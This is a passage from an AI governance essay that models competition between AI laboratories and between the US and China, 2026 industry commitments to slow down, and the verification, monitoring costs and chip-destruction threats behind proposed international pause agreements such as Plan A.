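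Preventing theft protects the lead but makes a domestic slowdown less effective at slowing China, because a follower that copies less also depends less on the leader's speed. If diffusion is half as strong in the simple version, an American halt reduces the follower's progress in the first year by 3.7 months instead of six.

### When a domestic rule raises global risk

Gan also tests the domestic rules described earlier against a follower that never slows down. Without the follower, the monthly risk cap and the lag on research models both lowered the risk. The table shows the chance of catastrophe from either country once the follower is included.

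| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part caused by the follower | Global risk if both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Minimum shares, 5% left for capability research | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
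| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The cap and the lag make the first column worse because they slow the leader when its systems are already very capable. This gives the follower time to get close, and two countries then run dangerous systems for many months. Gan also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at only half the rate the leader does at full speed. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly, and a pause at the start places the delay when systems are least dangerous.

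However, the first column assumes that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both projects, for example by using its AI to intervene. A fast American finish then protects the world from China's unfinished project. If China would carry on anyway, the last column applies, where the lag on research models lowers global risk slightly and the cap makes almost no difference. So people who doubt that a winner could safely shut down the other project have less reason to accept that these rules raise global risk.

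The follower in the model also never responds to American restraint, but the AI Futures Project thinks China might adopt similar rules because it too wants AI development to be safe.

### Why more competitors race harder

Competition within one country can also make developers faster and less careful. The classic model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by giving up safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams more information about their own or their rivals' capabilities.

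In a simple case, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team whose skill minus safety is highest wins, and every team thinks losing is as bad as disaster.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*. If every team knows every team's skill, the second-best team gives up all its safety in the hope of winning, and the best team keeps only as much as its lead allows, with the lead averaging 1/(*n* + 1).

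| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Average risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, it is more likely that one is close behind the leader. Information can still help a team that discovers it is far ahead, but on average it raises the risk when there are more teams.

Knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous, but it can also make an agreement to slow down easier. The teams in the model choose once and can't make such an agreement, so the result doesn't mean that AI companies should hide their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to maintain a slower pace.

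Gan's own model of competing laboratories asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce danger before a laboratory accepted it:

> required reduction in danger = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much value is lost when arrival is delayed by a month. *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and *κ* measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning.

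The first term grows with *N* because a catastrophe would ruin every laboratory, but each counts only its own losses. With three laboratories, this term is 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds 7.5%, making the total about 8.3%. On the earlier scale, where a danger of 1.386 means a 75% chance of catastrophe, 8.3% is 0.083. A single laboratory would need only 0.25%.

| Laboratories | Required reduction in danger | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
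|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under the best common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The values in the row for three laboratories are inputs. Gan chose *κ* so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, and took the 75% risk from racing from the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The table also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't directly add danger if every laboratory keeps the same research share. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each laboratory may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one laboratory to five.

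Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

Publishing every discovery immediately would in theory work as well as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. But the publications would also reach foreign developers and speed up diffusion, an effect this model leaves out.

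### What companies agreed to in 2026

In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to slow down together. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. It says competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools themselves, before the government gets involved.

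Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by mid-August there was still no formal agreement to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

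Sam Altman and Elon Musk didn't endorse the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to slow a race in which companies use their newest models for their own research.

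At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and independent audits. It has no penalties and no limits on speed, so Gan argues that it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. In his model, even if audits led all three laboratories to raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, they would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

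On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before moving to the next level. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how accurately a model predicts text, but that Pachocki admits laboratories calculate this differently. Amodei wants a government body that can block dangerous models, while OpenAI did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

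| Measure | Who has adopted or proposed it | Does it slow capability research? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it | No |
| Safety controls and audits | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord | No |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research | Anthropic | Slightly, at one company |
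| Postponed training run | Anthropic | Yes, for at least six weeks at one company |
| Shared limits on capability | OpenAI proposes it | Yes, if companies comply |

The commitments that companies share are about oversight, while commitments that slow a company down are still unilateral. OpenAI's training pauses came earlier and followed safety problems at the company. The racing model would predict roughly this split, because a company can let in an outside evaluator without falling behind.

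Antitrust law may also discourage a joint slowdown. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, since competitors who agree to hold back can look like a cartel. American guidance allows regulators to weigh the benefits and harms of some joint work on standards. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

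A law would remove much of this problem, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies could afford the fixed costs of Amodei's rules and small ones couldn't. If he is right, rules meant to slow the leaders would also protect them from new competitors. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the frontier begins, so it is hard to judge how many smaller companies they would affect.

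### The case for and against a single project

A government could eliminate domestic competition by merging the leading laboratories or running a national project. In Gan's equation, a single laboratory has no rival to take the prize and bears the industry's whole loss from a catastrophe, so it chooses the slow path with a 6% risk. A single project would also be easier to secure, and other countries would have only one American developer to negotiate with.

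However, that path leaves out foreign competitors. In Gan's follower model, an American project that spent only 0.06% of its compute on capability research would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. If safety research stays at 5% of compute, the best constant share for capability research that keeps the lead is 2.5%. The chance of catastrophe worldwide is then 57%, compared with 80% in a full race, but most of the benefit of ending domestic competition is lost.

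A merged project might also choose to go faster. If three equal laboratories pooled their compute and still spent half of it on capability research, Gan's equations imply that takeoff would last about 12.5 months instead of 18. A government that created the project to beat China might well want this. Under a plan like Strategic Advantage, a merger would end the race between domestic laboratories but intensify the international one.

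The most serious objection to a merger is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled the only leading project would have the most capable AI, and no domestic rival would be strong enough to resist its misuse. Forethought roughly guesses that a dominant United States would face a substantial risk of a coup. Gan's figures cover only catastrophic failure and loss of control over AI, so a merger could reduce the risks he measures and still make the overall outcome worse. Employees who objected to how the project was run would also have fewer other places to work, and outsiders would have no comparable developer to check its claims against.

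Critics already say plans that keep the companies separate concentrate too much power, and a national project would strengthen their objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, especially under the influence of a company that was winning the race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

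A common rule for separate laboratories could provide much of the safety benefit of a single project. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, three laboratories under the best common rule develop AI at the same speed and with the same risk as one laboratory, but control remains divided among three companies. A merger would still prevent any company from secretly breaking the rule to get ahead. Whether that is worth the extra concentration of power depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating and on who could restrain the merged project.

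### Polarity as both a scenario and a goal

On a scenario grid, polarity (the number of leading developers) usually describes the world in which a policy has to work. But some policies aim to change polarity, and people disagree about the direction. Strategic Advantage aims for one leader, while someone worried about coups may want several. Scoring a merger in the "several leaders" column has the same problem as scoring a pause under short timelines, because each policy can change the condition it is judged under.

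An analyst can also count the risk of a coup twice, by including it in the value of the "one leader" cell and then subtracting a further penalty from every policy that reduces the number of developers.

It also helps to count companies and countries separately, since a policy can move them in opposite directions.

| Policy | Leading American companies | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| American cap on training runs | Closer together until the cap ends | Smaller |
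| Worldwide cap on training runs | Closer together until the cap ends | Probably smaller until the cap ends |
| Pause by the leading American company alone | A rival may take the lead | Little change if that rival is close behind |
| Common American rule on research shares | About as close as before | Smaller, though China slows too |
| Merger into a national project | One | Larger if the project races, smaller if it slows down |

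## Can an agreement to pause outlast the changes it causes?

If the United States and China both pause, neither loses ground to the other, so a joint pause can last longer than one country's pause. But if companies keep installing chips during the pause, a country that secretly resumes research needs less and less time to pull ahead. Its rival then has less time to notice and respond, so the two countries have to watch each other more closely to keep the agreement going.

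A grid that scores "pause" as a lasting state leaves this out, along with the fast takeoff that could follow if the agreement collapsed after several years of chip building.

### How long a country has to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a joint pause between the leader and follower described earlier. The follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The agreement stops capability research in both countries, but compute still doubles every six months.

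If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. The time it has is the response window:

> response window = follower's catch-up time − time the leader needs to restart

In the main example, Gan assumes that restarting is immediate, so the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. A follower that waits a year before cheating has four times as much compute and catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began at month 12, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

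### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to sign such an agreement and keep to it. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

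These values come from assumed inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan says the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

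Monitoring is measured by how many times a month, on average, it would detect a country that was cheating. If it detects a breach in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. The agreement has to meet two conditions:

> enough monitoring to deter cheating: m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ response window
>
> cheap enough for both to accept: m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27

Here *m* is the amount of monitoring, and 27 is the assumed cost to each country per unit of monitoring. The first condition requires *m* to be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months, and the second requires it to be at most 0.056. Both can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9.

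| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring.

In this model, the minimum monitoring at the start of the pause would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter a government with these values from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. To cut its chance of success to 10%, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for.

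The date when the agreement fails depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
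| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides, without making a breakout more attractive. In a simulated 36-month pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Gan applies that cut to the assumed 10% risk, lowering it to 6.8%.

The mechanism is more believable than the dates. If compute didn't grow, the window wouldn't shrink. But the model also rests on the assumption that being overtaken is a decisive loss, which may be false. In the main example, the leader restarts on schedule when the 36-month pause ends and still reaches the most advanced AI before a follower that cheats from the start and gets no response, so cheating would be less tempting if only finishing first mattered.

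Whether the agreement can hold also depends on the assumed risks. When Gan uses the risks from his takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

An agreement that ends early can still be worth having. In the same scenario, a 12-month joint pause lowers the global risk from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. An agreement that ended openly in month 19 would therefore keep most of the benefit. A secret breakout would be much worse, because one side would stop pausing while the other still trusted the agreement.

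### Plan A's timetable and verification

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, is an unusually detailed proposal for such an agreement. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They let AI improve under a shared limit until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and then pause until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

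The ten-year delay assumes a very willing American government. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave realistically. The timetable therefore shows what an agreement might achieve if the United States wanted one, not how likely that is.

Verification begins with the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. Inspectors from both countries would make sure that new chips went only to approved data centres. They would also trace existing chips through sales records and large sites' electricity use, and move them to data centres that the other country could audit. The plan estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for monitoring what the chips are doing would take another year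 or two to develop.

The plan doesn't aim for a much longer delay, partly because arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Astral Codex Ten adds that a hidden project might succeed given enough time, and that dangerous AI may eventually take so little computing power to train that a few scattered machines would be enough.

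The response window would probably shrink more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example, where compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. Plan A projects that the world's compute will grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034. At 0.2, or about 60% a year, ninefold growth takes nearly five years, so the agreement might last just long enough for the planned pause.

But Plan A would also bring China much closer to the United States. Gan finds that if two equal countries pause, and a breakout is decisive once it gains 12 months of normal progress, cooperation can hold for only 12.4 months. Compute grows about fourfold in that time. At Plan A's rate, the same growth would take about three years. The period of cooperation might also be short from the start, because Plan A adds a great many chips before the pause begins.

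### Destroying the new chips if the deal fails

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines how dangerous those chips could be. Under Plan A, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

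Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

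The chips that each country had before the deal would be in storage, where this threat doesn't apply. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would go back to roughly the compute they started with, and takeoff would be no faster than those chips allowed. This would remove most of the hardware overhang, but not better algorithms, including any that the agreement had let researchers publish but not use.

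It would also change who was ahead. Forethought says that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost everything but their stored chips, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. But China would keep the algorithms it had gained, and probably better chip designs. If nobody carried out the threat, China would be much closer to the United States than before the deal.

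### What could stop the threat from working

The threatened attack or shutdown has to take effect before the takeoff it is meant to prevent. If a takeoff could finish within a week, a few days' delay in detecting a breach might be too long. A country that planned to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism, prepare troops to defend its data centres, and copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before the other side attacked. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

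Even with enough warning, a government might not carry out its threat to retaliate. Forethought considers this the most worrying problem. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. Both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robot industries, which by then could make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. That threat is much harder to believe than the one in Gan's game, where the injured country only has to restart its research, which leaves it better off than waiting.

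Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually make the decision without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but one false alarm could do enormous damage.

Small breaches may be harder to deal with than an obvious breakout. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method. Officials suspect that it makes models more capable, but by the time they investigate, companies in several countries have copied it. No president wants to threaten war over a slightly better chatbot, so the method stays in use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to monitor and destroy compute, but has no procedures for making decisions. Threatening to destroy compute doesn't help two governments settle whether an ambiguous result breaks the rules.

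The plan also relies on other countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Canada, Mongolia and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment have interests of their own, and that vulnerable data centres don't necessarily make a rivalry stable. A third AI power would add complications. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

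How much these weaknesses matter depends on what would happen without the plan. If an unrestricted takeoff would almost certainly be catastrophic, making it faster adds little danger. But Forethought argues that if a shortage of compute would have kept takeoff slow, and the risk of catastrophe was only 10%, a failed Plan A could create the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent.

### How fast could a hidden project go?

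A country might also cheat by using chips that inspectors never found. Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips worldwide at the start of 2029. Forethought puts the shares before the deal at 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips in each country, China would have about 240,000 hidden chips and the United States about 2.4 million. Plan A's example of a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 chips, which is roughly twice the estimate for China but only about a fifth of the estimate for the United States.

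A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do a year's work, especially when the agreement makes everyone publish their algorithms. The secret project seems to reach superintelligence only in about 2044, whereas an open race would have got there in 2031, a year after the restrictions take full effect. The AI Futures Project replied that compute largely determines the speed of research. In an open race, about half of the 200 million chips would have gone to AI research, which is 200 times as many as the secret project has.

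Whether that explains such a long delay depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. The table gives results for three values of the exponent that measures this response. The exponent is 0.5 in Gan's scenario and about 0.7 if ten times the compute makes takeoff five times as fast. The calculation holds algorithms and the number of hidden chips constant.

| Exponent | Time for the hidden project to do one year's work | Increase in research speed from 10,000 times the compute |
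|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.8 years | 10x |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 100x |
| 0.7 | 41 years | about 630x |

A delay of more than ten years is therefore plausible, but not if compute matters much less than Plan A assumes. Plan A faces a serious danger at either end of the table. If research depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are slow but the new chips are extremely dangerous. If research depends only weakly on compute, the new chips matter less, but a hidden project could succeed before the 2035 pause begins.

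The United States could also cheat faster than China, so China would have more reason to insist on thorough inspections. With an exponent of 0.5, the United States could do the year's work in about six and a half years using 2.4 million hidden chips.

A hidden project's real speed could be higher or lower than these figures. Published algorithms would help it, but its chips would wear out, which another reader expects to take about five years. Detection may also improve. The AI Futures Project expects to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors. However, one of its members gives such detectors only about a two-thirds chance if AI pauses at the level of top experts.

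### A longer shutdown, with or without a chip industry

Plan S, the AI Futures Project's alternative to Plan A, shuts down the development of more capable AI for much longer. Supporters hope it would gain more than 25 years. The project says Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but worries that the deal would probably break down eventually and the race would restart.

A long shutdown also does not reduce overhang if chips keep improving. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, the rate Belrose assumed, it would grow about 1,000-fold in 25 years. One reader therefore argues that Plan S should reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones, to give the world as much time as possible to negotiate a new agreement if the first failed.

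Another reader would have governments dismantle the chip supply chain altogether. They would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the machines those factories depend on, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The reader guesses that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

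The AI Futures Project replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more valuable. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would be tiny beside the known data centres under Plan A, but might be the most powerful anywhere in a world without advanced chips. If it also improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold over the years, it could come close to automating AI research while governments were still discussing how to restart development safely.

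The reader is less afraid of a secret AI project. Governments alarmed enough to destroy their own chip factories would probably not want one, and spies would probably find it if it existed. A hidden AI would also have no large robot industry or stock of chips to take over, so it would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. This argument is stronger if the hidden AI needs many factories to become dangerous than if it could do great harm through hacking or biology.

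The rebuilding time is a guess, but some evidence suggests it would be long. Another participant in the discussion cites a Reuters report on China's effort to make its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine. According to the report, China began trying in about 2019, completed a prototype in 2025 and hopes to produce working chips with it by 2028. China has a large chip industry and engineers who used to work for the only company that makes the machines. After a global dismantling, a country would start with less equipment, but it might have better records of how the machines worked.

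Forethought leans towards limiting chips from the start and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips later. But if they started with Plan A and found they couldn't detect breaches quickly enough, they would have to persuade companies and voters to give up existing data centres and factories.

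## How can a policy screen allow for axes that move?

A scenario grid is a simple policy screen, a quick comparison to find out which policies deserve closer study. Other fields have also had to compare policies that change the conditions they are judged under. For example, climate policy affects how much the planet warms, and a central bank's decisions affect the behaviour its forecasts rely on.

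### Climate pathways that leave out climate policy

Climate researchers keep a grid but describe the policy separately. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues, 2014) sets out a grid whose columns are pathways, which describe how societies and economies might develop without climate policy. The rows are levels of climate forcing, or how strongly human activity heats the planet by 2100. Assumptions about climate policy, such as which countries take part and when, form a third axis.

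The rows are outcomes, like timelines in an AI grid, but climate researchers don't treat them as fixed. The world could reach the highest rows without climate policy, but lower rows increasingly require it. To find a policy's effect, an analyst compares two scenarios with the same pathway, one with the policy and one without. A similar matrix for AI might put the cost of making chips in the columns and the arrival date of advanced AI in the rows.

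The method needs a rule for what counts as climate policy. Kriegler and colleagues ask whether governments would adopt a measure, at the same strength, if they had no climate goals. If a country requires some renewable energy for energy security, that requirement belongs in the pathway. If it then tightens the requirement in order to cut emissions, the extra part is climate policy. By the same rule, China's 2014 semiconductor policy belongs in the background of an AI grid, but a cap on training runs does not. American export controls are harder to place because they have several purposes. Kriegler and colleagues accept that some cases need judgement, but want analysts to classify every measure clearly as climate policy or not.

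The separation isn't perfect even for climate. Climate policy changes land and energy use, which are part of the pathways, so analysts have to adjust the pathways. AI analysts would have more trouble because they have nothing like the physical models that connect emissions to warming. The matrix also compares costs and benefits within each combination without giving the combination's probability, so it doesn't produce an overall score.

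### Separating uncertainties from levers

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, starts by sorting a problem into four lists: the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the levers the decision-maker can pull, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. To compare a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean technology, an analyst might list the future cost of solar panels as an uncertainty and the tax and subsidy as levers. A model of how companies adopt technology would then calculate emissions.

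Under this system, "AI arrives within five years" can't be an uncertainty if one of the levers is a pause, so the model has to calculate the arrival date. Analysts can run the model for many combinations of assumptions without first agreeing on a forecast. They then look for the conditions in which each policy fails, and prefer policies that do well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures.

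However, an analyst can still put timelines on the wrong list, and each of the thousands of model runs would then repeat the grid's mistake. The method also needs a believable model. Existing models of AI progress differ on basic matters, such as whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, so a careful analyst would have to run several.

### When people respond to the policy

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the forecasting models that governments were using in the 1970s. Economists fitted the models to past data, then changed the policy and kept everything else the same. In simplified form:

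> next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ)

Here *θ* describes how people behave, for example how much of their income they spend. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so *θ* changes when the policy does. Past data seemed to link higher inflation with higher output, and the models wrongly implied that a government could permanently have more of both. Output rises only when inflation surprises people, so the gain disappears once they expect it.

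Some economists hoped that behaviour would change slowly enough for the old equations to work for a few quarters. Lucas calls this hope "false and misleading", partly because some policies change behaviour immediately. If a government adds a surcharge to income tax and says it is temporary, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

AI developers might respond to the length of a pause in a similar way. If they know it will end in two years, they have reason to order chips for that date, but much less reason if they expect it to last decades. Analysts therefore need to specify how long a pause lasts and how it ends before they estimate its effects.

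Lucas proposes estimating how behaviour depends on policy, which he thinks is feasible only when governments follow rules that people understand. Economists can study decades of different tax and monetary policies, but AI developers have never been through a long pause, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to provide much evidence of how they would respond.

### Optimisation when the decision changes the odds

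Optimisation research treats this problem most directly. Standard methods assume that probabilities stay the same whatever the planner does, but some researchers now drop this assumption. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a company whose research spending affects its chance of a technological breakthrough.

Pantuso and Hewitt (2025), in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, divide the possible decisions into groups and give each group its own probabilities. The planner then looks for the decision *x* with the lowest total cost:

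> total cost = cost of x now + Σ P(scenario given x's group) × later cost(x, scenario)

This has the same form as the corrected score for a grid, with costs in place of values. Pantuso and Hewitt distinguish such problems from those in which a decision affects when people learn something. For example, an energy company learns how much gas a reservoir holds only after drilling. A pause could have both effects, since it might change takeoff speed and give researchers time to learn how hard alignment is.

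*Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version very close to a transition table, in which the list of scenarios stays fixed and decisions change only their probabilities. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) adds that planners can choose a decision because it reduces uncertainty. An AI policy might similarly be worth adopting because it rules out the fastest takeoffs.

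*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) tests how much planners lose by ignoring such effects. In one problem, a seller sets prices and orders stock, and higher prices reduce demand. Accounting for this reduced the gap between a plan's predicted and actual results by up to 65% on average. The better plans tended to look more expensive on paper, and medium and large problems took the computer 2 to 25 times as long to solve.

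All these methods need someone to specify how the decision changes the probabilities. This is the difficult part, since computing time isn't a problem for a grid with four cells. A seller can learn from past sales how customers respond to prices, but an AI policy analyst has no such record for pauses. Even outside AI, the field is fairly undeveloped. According to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019), most earlier research dealt with decisions that affect when information arrives, and much less of it dealt with decisions that change probabilities.

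### Choosing the baseline and the axes

A screen for AI policy can combine parts of these methods, starting with a written baseline policy. Kriegler and colleagues suggest a "no new policy" baseline, which keeps existing measures until they expire and adds nothing afterwards. In December 2026, such a baseline for AI would include the American chip export rules and the postponement of Anthropic's training run until January. It would leave out the bills that Congress hasn't passed and the capability limits that OpenAI has proposed.

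The forecasts have to match this baseline. If forecasters have allowed for a new policy, the analyst can take it out again:

> chance without the policy = (overall chance − chance of the policy × chance with it) ÷ (1 − chance of the policy)

The earlier 36% forecast of a fast takeoff included a 20% chance of a pause, so the adjusted forecast is (0.36 − 0.2 × 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 30%.

Next, the analyst should look for deeper parameters that help determine timelines or takeoff speed but that the policy probably doesn't change. A good candidate is the returns to software research, meaning how much each improvement in AI software helps produce further improvements, because a pause can change when a discovery is made without changing how useful it is.

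Suppose these returns are equally likely to be high, medium or low, so that takeoff at full speed would last 9, 18 or 36 months. The next table shows the effect of a 12-month pause just before takeoff, calculated with Gan's equations.

| Returns to software research | Takeoff without a pause | After a pause, compute still growing | After a pause, compute frozen during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 months | 5.1 months | 9 months |
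| Medium | 18 months | 11.2 months | 18 months |
| Low | 36 months | 26.0 months | 36 months |

If "fast" means less than a year, the pause raises the chance of a fast takeoff from one third to two thirds when compute keeps growing, because the medium case then takes less than a year. If compute stops growing during the pause, the chance remains one third. The analyst has kept the probabilities of the deeper parameter fixed and calculated how cases move between cells instead of guessing.

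Lucas's criticism can apply to deeper parameters too. After the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers turned towards methods that save compute. A long cap might have the same effect everywhere, making research depend less on chips. The analyst should therefore ask whether the policy would change each parameter, however technical it sounds. Polarity is especially hard to replace with anything deeper, because it depends on what governments and companies choose to do, so it is better to keep polarity as an axis and estimate directly how the policy would move it.

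### A transition table for a pause

For each cell a world could be in under the baseline policy, a transition table gives the chance that the new policy moves it to each of the other cells. In the invented example below, "short" means that AI would arrive within five years, and the values are chances of a good outcome.

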